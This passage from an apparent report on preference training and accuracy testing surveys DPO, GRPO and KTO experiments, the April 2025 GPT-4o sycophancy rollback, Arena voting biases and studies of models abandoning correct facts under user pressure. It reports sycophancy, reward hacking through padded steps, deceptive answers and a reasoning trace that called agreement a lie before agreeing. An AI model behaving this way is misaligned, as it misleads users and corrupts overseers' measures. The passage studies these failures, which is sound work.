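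The team also varied how often the model wrote new responses. In offline DPO, the original model writes them all before training begins. In online DPO, the latest version of the model writes new ones at every update. Semi-online DPO also uses newer versions of the model, but switches to the latest one only every so many updates. A program always labelled the mathematics responses by comparing the final answer with a key. The team left out multiple-choice problems, because a model can get these right by guessing, and problems that ask for a proof, because the program couldn't mark them.

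Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 47.4% on MATH-500. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, online DPO to 58.7% and GRPO to 58.1%. Semi-online DPO reached 57.2% with a refresh every 10 updates and 58.9% with one every 100. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so all the methods that used fresh responses did about equally well. The extra likelihood term that Pang and colleagues found so useful made no difference here, apparently because the chosen responses weren't becoming much less likely even without it.

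For ordinary user requests, which have no answer key, the team kept online DPO but took the labels from a reward model. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training with online DPO | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Mathematics, labels from an answer check | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| User requests, labels from a reward model | 35.0% | 62.8% |
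| Both together | 57.3% | 65.6% |

Switching the training data changed accuracy on MATH-500 by almost 24 percentage points, while switching between online DPO and GRPO changed it by less than one. The model with the much higher win rate was far worse at mathematics than before training. Further training on user requests also lowered the accuracy of a model that had already learned from the answer check, from 58.7% to 33.3%.

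However, the prompts changed along with the labels, so the labels may not be the only cause of the worse results. A cleaner experiment would train on the same mathematics problems with labels from a reward model. Wen and colleagues held the problems fixed when they compared training on true correctness with training on imitations of human approval, and only true correctness made their models more accurate.

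### Misleading patterns in the training data

As in the hotel experiment, even correct labels can teach a model to rely on irrelevant details. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested this at the data company Scale AI in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training examples and trained three Llama models using supervised training, DPO or KTO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) uses single responses labelled good or bad, rather than pairs. It makes the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely, relative to the reference model.

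The table gives average accuracy with the pattern in 10% of the data, then in 90%.

| Pattern in the correct answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: always between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
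| Documents: come late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents: are always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised training does better on tasks that require close attention to a long context. "Better" here refers to the level of accuracy rather than its stability, since supervised training usually scored higher on questions about documents but also suffered the two largest drops. Its accuracy collapsed when nearly all the correct answers in training were "no answer".

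DPO's scores hardly changed in any of these conditions, possibly because the training had little effect on the models. DPO ran for one pass through the data, while supervised training ran for three at about seven times the learning rate. The 162 models in the comparison didn't include the three original models, so the results don't show whether DPO resisted misleading patterns or barely learned anything. Accuracy on the instruction-following tasks was near zero in many conditions, so those tasks don't help answer this question.

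### Rewarding steps and answers together

Rewarding right answers can improve reasoning indirectly. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, offer a simple model of how this works. Let $v$ be the share of responses with valid reasoning, and $g$ the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, then

$$\text{accuracy} = v + g(1-v)$$

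With $v$ at 50% and $g$ at 20%, accuracy is 60%, and one in six right answers rests on invalid reasoning. If training raises $v$ to 80%, accuracy rises to 84% and that share falls to one in 21. But training could instead raise $g$, for instance by teaching the model to recognise likely answers, and an answer check would also reward that change. If $g$ rises to 50% while $v$ stays at 50%, accuracy rises to 75%, but a third of the right answers rest on invalid reasoning.

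Lin and colleagues measured the effect of adding step labels. Their method, Step-KTO, applies KTO to the whole response and to each step. A program checked the final answers, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had access to a reference solution, judged the steps. After three rounds of training, another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, checked the solutions that reached the right answer for errors. The last column combines the first two measures.

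| Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Right answers with a wrong step | Right answer and no wrong step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| KTO, answer labels only | 60.6% | 21.1% | 47.8% |
| Step-KTO, step and answer labels | 63.2% | 19.9% | 50.6% |

Answer labels alone brought most of the improvement on every measure. The original model reached the right answer with a wrong step on about 73 problems, the KTO model on 64 and the Step-KTO model on 63. Adding step labels therefore produced more right answers with sound working, but hardly reduced the number with a wrong step. These counts depend on a model's ability to spot errors, and nobody checked them by hand.

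Adding step scores directly to the reward can also do harm. Ye, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, adding the average score from a process reward model to the reward for the right answer. The model learned to write long, repetitive steps that scored well, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 47.3%, against 49.9% for GRPO with answer rewards alone.

Their own method, PROF, uses the step scores only to select training examples. The model writes more solutions than training will use. Among those with right answers, the method keeps the ones with the highest step scores, and among those with wrong answers, it keeps either the lowest-scoring ones or a random selection. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can't raise its reward by padding its steps. Padding might still help a solution get through the filter, so the method also penalises solutions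 with too many steps.

PROF raised average accuracy to 51.7%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning in 6% of the PROF-trained model's right answers, compared with 8% after ordinary GRPO. The filter is far from perfect. In a sample from the original model, 26% of right answers had flawed reasoning. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, while dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. On a small Llama model, the version that filtered only right answers reached 25.4% accuracy, compared with 23.6% for ordinary GRPO and 22.7% for the version that also filtered wrong answers by score.

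### Choosing a strategy for a new kind of problem

A developer who wants a model to reason in a particular way needs the habit to carry over to problems unlike those in training. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) tested whether this happens when a model is trained to choose between eight strategies, such as working backwards or verifying each result. For each of 450 problems, a model wrote one solution with each strategy, and a small judge model scored the solutions for correctness, efficiency and coherence. The first stage of training paired the best-scoring strategy with each of the others. The second paired weaker and stronger solutions that used the same strategy, so that the model also learned to apply it.

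The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The first row averages accuracy over the three benchmarks that supplied the training problems, and the other rows are for benchmarks that the model hadn't trained on.

| Problems | Chose the best strategy | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 44% → 76% | 48.3% → 54.2% |
| GSM8K | 48.3% → 62.7% | 69.8% → 72.3% |
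| MATH-500 | 42.6% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 64.8% |
| U-MATH (university level) | 31.2% → 49.8% | 6.9% → 8.2% |

The preference for suitable strategies partly carried over to the new benchmarks. The trained model still failed to choose the best strategy, as determined by the judge model, on between a third and a half of problems. Better choices also didn't always lead to right answers. On U-MATH, the model chose the best strategy 18.6 points more often but gave the right answer only 1.3 points more often. Choosing a strategy also doesn't guarantee that the model follows it.

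The judge's scores are also a partial test of the numerical ratings that Zhao and colleagues recommend using alongside rankings. With all the training data, the new method matched 58.9% of held-out preferences, compared with 56.4% for DPO on plain labels. With a quarter of the data, it did slightly worse than DPO, matching 45.6% compared with 46.8%.

### Encouraging a method and guaranteeing one

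Suppose a developer requires every solution to a speed problem to end with a check, in which the model multiplies the speed by the time and confirms the distance. Before training, 60% of responses include the check, and after training 90% do. This is a large improvement, but in a job made up of ten such problems, all ten responses would include the check only about 35% of the time, if the omissions are independent.

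A response can also include a check without carrying it out. Response B in the train example, which gave 85 km/h, could end with the line "Check: 85 × 2.25 = 180". The product is actually 191.25, so doing the multiplication would have exposed the error. If 300 of the 900 checks after training are written but not carried out, only 600 responses use the method, which may be no more than before. Labels that reward the appearance of a check would encourage this, just as labels for backtracking could reward pointless reversals. Ye, Yu and colleagues observed a real case in which a model produced repetitive steps because steps of that form earned the reward.

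A developer can guarantee a procedure by having a program run it. The model reads the problem and fills in three values (180 km, 2 hours and 15 minutes). The program then converts the time, divides, and multiplies back to check the result, and it will never skip that check. If the program's output is the answer the user sees, its record of the steps is also a faithful account of the calculation. But the model can misread the problem and supply the wrong values, and the program will carry out the right procedure on them.

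For formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of how the model found it or how often its attempts fail. The guarantee covers the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that it means the same as the original question. An accepted proof also isn't evidence that the model found the result by the steps it wrote down.

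When a full formal proof isn't practical, a developer can test each output and reject those that fail. For example, a program could find the line that begins with "Check", redo the multiplication and withhold the response if the result doesn't match. Every released response then passes the test, though the system may sometimes return no answer. Training reduces the number of attempts needed to get a response that passes. If 60% of responses pass, the system needs 1.67 attempts on average, and if 90% pass, it needs 1.11. These averages assume that each attempt has the same chance of passing, but a model may fail every time on certain problems.

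If the test is a judge model, rejection makes failures rarer but does not guarantee that the reasoning is sound. Suppose 10% of responses lack a real check, and the judge accepts a fifth of these along with all the good ones. About 2% of the released responses will then lack the check. Training the model to satisfy the same judge could raise that share again, as false acceptance rose in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

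## Evidence from deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots receive approval ratings from far more people than a laboratory could recruit. They can use these ratings both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. Training can then introduce a flaw that pleases users, and the pre-release test can miss it because it relies on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI has described one such case in detail.

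### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

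The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, and considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe as well as whether users like them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

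A made-up example shows how changes that each pass testing alone can still cause a problem when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid response one point above an agreeable one, while each of two new signals scores the agreeable response two points higher. If one new signal gets a weight of 0.2 and the primary signal keeps 0.8, the candid response leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If both new signals get 0.2 and the primary signal keeps 0.6, the agreeable response leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. OpenAI hasn't published its weights and names only one new reward signal, so the other changes may have worked differently.

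Before the release, the company had four kinds of evidence about the model:

- Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model. Such trials track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some worried more about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy.
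- Safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The results were good but the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI released the model because the trial users liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

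The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn more of them should do well in a trial that counts them, whatever else has changed. As a simple separate check, a tester could have described the same business plan as the user's own in one conversation and as a stranger's in another, then counted how often the model's verdict changed. This test doesn't rely on users' approval or require agreement about whether the plan is good. It would have stopped the update only if OpenAI had been willing to block a release over the result.

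After the release, OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and that hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality could block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release.

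OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may discourage flattery that users soon tire of. But people can stay satisfied for years with a false answer that never causes them trouble, so the new tests are more relevant to accuracy.

This case is unusually informative because the developer knew what it had changed, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn. It also did not report that the update made factual answers less accurate. The episode is strong evidence that a sycophantic model can do well on measures of user approval, but only indirect evidence about factual errors.

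### What votes on comparison sites reward

Public comparison sites collect preferences that outsiders can study. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how this works on Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", a judgement that an ordinary preference pair can't record. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. The votes determine a public ranking and can also become training data, as they did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

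Voters don't have to check any facts. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what they reward on a version of the site for models that search the web and cite their sources. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. They added features of the responses, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how strongly each was associated with winning.

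Responses with more citations tended to win. To test whether the citations had to support their claims, the team had a language model compare each cited page with the corresponding claim in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. For either kind, a lead of one unit on the team's normalised scale corresponds to a win rate of about 57% in an otherwise even comparison. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes.

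These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Responses with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that voters liked, and a claim can be true even if the page cited for it is irrelevant. But training on these votes would do little to teach a model to choose supporting citations over irrelevant ones. Checking the cited pages, as the team's program did, would show which citations support their claims.

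Voters also tended to favour responses that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to disfavour those that cited Wikipedia. These preferences may be reasonable in many cases. The team read rejected responses that cited Wikipedia and found that the articles were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about current events.

The votes did contain some information about factual quality. Miroyan and colleagues entered the same Gemini model with and without web search in the general chat arena, and hid the citations. Neither version had a significant advantage across all prompts, but voters preferred the version with search on factual questions (p = 0.012). The team attributes this preference to more precise figures, dates and names. Search probably made many of these details more accurate, but the experiment didn't measure their accuracy, and invented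 details can look just as precise.

Length had a coefficient of 0.33 across all prompts but 0.16 on factual questions, so voters cared less about length when they wanted a fact. Only 19% of prompts were factual look-ups. A ranking based on all the votes therefore mostly reflects other kinds of request.

Ranking sites can adjust for some of these influences. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes the method that Arena.ai, the successor to Chatbot Arena, has used for the default view of its leaderboard since May 2025. In simplified form, the formula is

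$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma^\top(z_A - z_B)\big)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two models' ratings. The vector $z$ contains a response's length and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly each of these features is associated with votes. If one model beats another 58% of the time and its extra length accounts for 0.33 points in the formula, the two models have equal ratings after the adjustment.

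Whether this makes a ranking fairer depends on why people prefer the longer response. If the extra text contains a useful explanation, the adjustment removes part of the model's real advantage. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that a 2024 analysis of Arena votes couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. Its own analysis covers about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, collected by Compar:IA, a site backed by the French government. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning, though many of the associations with formatting, length and language overlapped.

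Arena.ai's adjustment for length and formatting does not account for vocabulary, tone, agreement with the user or the relevance of citations. It changes the ranking but not the votes, so a developer who trains on the votes still trains on voters' style preferences. The adjusted rating estimates which model people would prefer if the responses had the same length and formatting, not which model is right more often.

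### Pressing a model with a false claim

Another way to study deployed models is to test whether they keep a correct answer when a user disagrees. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the results for seven models, which gave 5,000 responses each.

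| Model | Responses affirming the false statement |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 12.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1 | below 1.5% each |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.08% |

ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed three of the 100 statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time, so a test that asked about each statement only once would have missed most of the problem. In some conversations it alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Annotators also counted a response as an affirmation if it rejected the statement but introduced another significant falsehood. The percentages therefore include some ordinary errors as well as agreement with the user.

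The researchers then showed each model its own false responses in a new conversation. According to Kelley in *Study*, a report from the university, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of theirs. These models evidently had enough information to reject the claims, but something about the long conversation had kept them from using it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made only four errors and corrected none of them.

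In another experiment, the prompts grew more argumentative and ended in insults. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the most persuadable, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. A study described in Stuff (2026) avoided some uncertainty about what models know by having them check statements about films or books first. When challenged afterwards, the models often accepted statements they had already identified as false.

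The seven models in the Arizona study are now old. In November 2026, TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* reported on work by the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M, presented at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. The researchers found that enough pushing could get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as the claim that the Earth is flat.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same two universities, tested more recent models on 100 questions that each contained a false assumption and another 100 that asked for advice based on a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who was sure the assumption was true. For up to 25 turns, it read each response and chose whether to reply with plain disagreement or one of 23 fallacies.

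Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the responses. It recorded a "collapse" only when the tested model asserted the false assumption or the stereotype as a general truth. The table shows the share of conversations that had collapsed by each point. The results on facts include the conversations in which the model failed to give the correct fact at the start.

| Model | Failed to give the fact at the start | Facts: within 5 turns | Facts: within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 25 turns |
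|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% | 20% |

GPT-5.6 Terra began with the correct fact in 98 conversations and abandoned it in 63 of them. A test of only the first response would have scored its accuracy at 98%. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88% of a sample of 100 responses, so the judge's errors are unlikely to explain rates this high. The results for Claude Sonnet 5 are less certain because it judged its own responses.

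These rates don't show that newer models are worse than the seven older ones. The Arizona figures are shares of responses, whereas these are shares of conversations with at least one collapse. The questions also differed, and a simulated user who invents new arguments is harder to resist than one who repeats a sentence. When Tang and colleagues replaced the simulated user with fixed scripts from an earlier benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate within five turns fell from 50% to 20%. A fair comparison would test old and new models with the same procedure.

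Models often collapsed even though their written reasoning still contained the correct fact. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and maintained this until the twelfth turn. Its reasoning then described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but its response agreed with the user and omitted the note. Across the four models with visible reasoning, the reasoning still contained the correct fact in 50% to 83% of collapses on factual questions. Missing knowledge alone can't explain these errors, and adding more facts to the model would probably not prevent them.

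The model weakened its position after an emotional appeal in 44% of turns, compared with 20% after an appeal to logic and 22% after plain disagreement. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics. If it saved emotional appeals for conversations in which the model was already weakening its position, they would look more effective than they were.

There is little evidence yet on models newer than these. TWiT reports that the University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since the work presented at EMNLP. TWiT's presenter also tested GPT-6. It kept its answers through three challenges on each of two easy facts, the capital of Australia and whether 51 is prime, but this is a much weaker test than 25 turns on 100 questions. When he asked who was at fault in an invented quarrel, it blamed the same person whichever side he took, but after two further challenges it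 softened a firm verdict to "only slightly".

### Tracing an error to a stage of training

A deployed model has been through several stages of training, and it runs with standing instructions and sometimes a memory of the user. Its behaviour alone therefore seldom shows that preference training caused an error.

All four commercial models resisted pressure better on stereotypes than on facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because training for harmlessness penalises endorsing a stereotype, while no equivalent objective teaches a model to defend a correct fact. This is plausible, but how they counted collapses may also have contributed. They did not count a response that advised a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were "out to get you", because it didn't assert the stereotype as a general truth.

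If the suggestion is right, developers could make suitable preference pairs without relying on anyone's approval. The chosen response would keep to a checked fact, and the rejected one would abandon it under pressure. Developers would also need pairs in which the user is right and the chosen response accepts the correction, because otherwise the model might learn to reject valid corrections too.

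Comparing versions of one model should bring researchers closer to the cause of sycophancy. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested 17 models and found that alignment tuning increased sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning reduced it. But "alignment tuning" can include training on both demonstrations and preferences, so the finding doesn't separate their effects.

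Tang and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. On stereotypes, the base model collapsed in 8% of conversations, the instruction-tuned version in 44% and the reasoning version in 62%. The base model often just repeated a fixed reply, which counted as holding its position, so its low rate doesn't show that later training made the model more likely to collapse. The team excluded the base model from further analysis. The reasoning version's higher rate conflicts with the earlier finding that reasoning training helps.

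Sycophancy can change without any training. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of interactions from 38 people and found that giving a model a memory profile of the user often made it more agreeable, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Chrobak (2026) reports that Stanford researchers made models more critical by telling them to begin their output with "wait a minute".

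Researchers with copies of a model from just before and just after preference training could test both in the same conversations, with the same instructions and no memory of the user. If the later copy abandoned more correct answers, they could train the earlier copy again on the same prompts with fact-checked labels to test whether the original labels caused this.

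## Choosing held-out prompts that match the intended use

Comparing a model just before and just after preference training reveals a change in accuracy only if someone counts correct answers on suitable prompts. Developers usually have the training loss, the accuracy on held-out preference pairs, and the win rate, but these measure agreement with the judge who made the labels, or with a similar judge.

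### Three measures of agreement

The training loss falls as the model learns to favour the chosen responses in its training data, whether or not those responses are true. With enough passes through the data, the model can also memorise the pairs and reach a low loss without learning anything that helps on new prompts.

Held-out pairs guard against memorisation. The usual measure is the share of new pairs in which the model rates the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Suppose judges chose the less accurate response in 150 of 1,000 such pairs. A model that always favoured accuracy would score 85%, while one that had also learned the judges' mistakes could score 100%. The responses in the pairs are also ready-made, and the model might rarely write them itself. Zhang and Ranganath criticise the measure for this reason, and cite earlier experiments in which it correlated only weakly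 with win rate.

Win rate depends on what the model writes, but if the people who labelled the training pairs couldn't spot a false date, similar people won't spot it in the final comparison either.

### Defining the job and sampling from it

To measure accuracy, a developer needs prompts that resemble the model's actual work and have known answers. A travel insurer building an assistant for its customers, for example, could define accuracy as telling customers whether their own policy covers an event and stating the conditions and limits correctly. "Answers questions accurately" would be too vague to test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends writing down such a definition, and what it excludes, before running any test. This guidance, from nine countries and the European Union,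 also recommends measuring the parts of a task separately, which in this example are finding the right clause and applying it.

The best prompts come from real customer requests. The insurer could take a random sample of customers' past messages and remove the names, without correcting spelling mistakes, filling in missing details or cutting earlier turns of the conversation. If the service is new, staff who answer the phones could write prompts from their call records. Questions that developers invent are likely to be clearer than real ones, and therefore easier.

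A random sample will contain few of the cases where an error does the most harm. If 2% of messages come from people who need urgent treatment abroad, a sample of 400 will include about eight of them. The insurer could instead sample 300 ordinary messages and 100 urgent ones. Suppose the model answers 10% of the ordinary messages and 30% of the urgent ones incorrectly. The raw error rate is 15%, but weighting each group by its share of real traffic gives 10.4%. The insurer should also report the 30% error rate, because it barely affects the weighted average.

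Synthetic prompts can cover rare situations for which there are too few real examples. OpenAI generated such prompts for safety tests of its GPT-Live voice models, and warned that the scores do not indicate how the models perform across all traffic.

The test set should also include questions with no answer, such as one about an event the policy doesn't mention, or a request to claim a benefit that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes two tests of this kind. In one, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. Its earlier o3 model gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. The other test, AbstentionBench, consists of questions that are unanswerable, ill-posed or missing information. The share of these that the model rightly declined to answer rose only from 44% to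 53%. The improvement may have been so much larger on the image test because that test resembled GPT-5's training, which included requests with important content removed.

### How OpenAI tests facts on real traffic

OpenAI measured GPT-5's factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, using a judge model with web access to check the claims. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in the GPT-5 system card compares two new models with the models they replaced.

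| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| Its successor, gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| Its successor, gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The last column matters because a model can make fewer errors by stating fewer facts. Both new models stated slightly fewer correct facts, but a smaller share of their claims was wrong, so brevity can't explain the whole improvement. These models differ from their predecessors in much more than preference training, so the table can't show what that training contributed.

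OpenAI has since also tested models on conversations that users flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that on these prompts, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. For example, if errors were independent, a response with ten claims and a 5% error rate per claim would contain at least one error 40% of the time. With twelve claims and a 4% error rate, the figure would be 39%. A developer has to decide whether the error rate per claim or per response matters for the job. For the insurer, one false statement could lead a customer to pay for treatment that the policy doesn't cover.

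OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again uses flagged conversations, and measures how often responses contain any error and how often they repeat the error the user reported. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts are much higher than in ordinary use.

Flagged conversations are a good source of hard cases, but they can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get 10% of prompts wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On a set of only the first model's errors, the first would be wrong every time and the second just 10% of the time, even though they are equally accurate overall. OpenAI's comparison would have some of this bias if many of the flagged errors came from the older model. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so the set will miss the convincing falsehoods that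 preference training is most likely to reward. A random sample, checked by someone who has the correct answers, avoids both problems.

Replaying old traffic can distort a test. For some tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the final response. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI suspects that removing the details caused false alarms. When it replayed the conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates differed from those in the original traffic. Any developer who replays conversations can run the same check with the original model, and a large difference means that the replay has changed the task.

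### Keeping the test separate from training

A random split of prompts into training and test sets is often not enough. If forty customers asked about the same clause on cancelled ferries, a random split will put some of their questions in each set. The model can then do well on the test by remembering the answer about ferries, even if it has become no better at reading policies.

The right split depends on what the model will have to handle. If it will face new policies, the insurer should keep every question about certain policies out of training. If it will face unfamiliar kinds of claim, the insurer should keep out whole topics. Training on older messages and testing on newer ones imitates conditions after launch, when both the policies and the customers' questions change. With any of these splits, it is still worth searching for near-copies across the sets, since insurers reuse wording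 from one policy to the next. The same rule applies to the preference pairs, any synthetic prompts made from them, and examples in the model's standing instructions.

Repeated testing can make a test set unreliable even if none of its prompts enter the training data. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a model, none truly better than the original, on a test where chance typically shifts the measured gain by 1.5 points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear to gain about 2.3 points. Yamamoto and Kawahara ran this risk on QuALITY when they chose their best checkpoints by accuracy on the test questions.

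The International Network therefore recommends three separate sets: a handful of prompts for exploration, a tuning set for choosing prompts and settings, and an evaluation set that nobody looks at until tuning is over. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for evaluation, but says the number of items matters more than the percentages. A developer looking for a small change in accuracy will usually need a larger evaluation set than this split provides.

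Before tuning begins, the developer should freeze the evaluation prompts, the reference answers, the marking rules and the main measure of success. If a reference answer later turns out to be wrong, the developer should correct it and mark every version of the model again.

### What a public benchmark can add

Public benchmarks are cheap, already have answers and let developers compare a model's scores with those of others. They can also reveal damage outside the intended job, such as the loss of mathematical ability that Lanchantin and colleagues found after training on user requests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces draft guidance from January 2026. It describes such tests as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every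 objective. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a draft method, released that August, for building assessments around an organisation's own goals.

A benchmark's questions may differ from the intended use in ways that its name doesn't reveal. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One of the paper's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

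A benchmark labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge" may not measure that ability specifically. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. In a further analysis of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact matching or a judge model) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

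General ability may explain much of this overlap, because a stronger model tends to do better at everything, and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for it. They also compared different models, so preference training could still improve one model's knowledge and harm its reasoning, even if the two usually go together. A developer shouldn't treat a higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark as evidence of better reasoning without reading the questions and seeing which answers changed.

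Contamination is another problem. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a benchmark and gets 60% of the other questions right, it will score 68%. The effect on a comparison before and after preference training depends on when the model saw the answers. If it saw them during next-word training, both versions may know them, which raises both scores and leaves fewer questions on which accuracy can change. If they were in the preference pairs, only the later version has seen them, and memorisation will look like a gain from training.

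Bean and colleagues point to large drops in accuracy when researchers tested models on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and consider contamination the likely cause. They recommend that benchmark developers keep some questions private. NIST (2026) has gone further with AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models on unseen data in an isolated environment. But the programme has started with three image-analysis tasks, so it can't yet test written answers.

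### A benchmark written by experts

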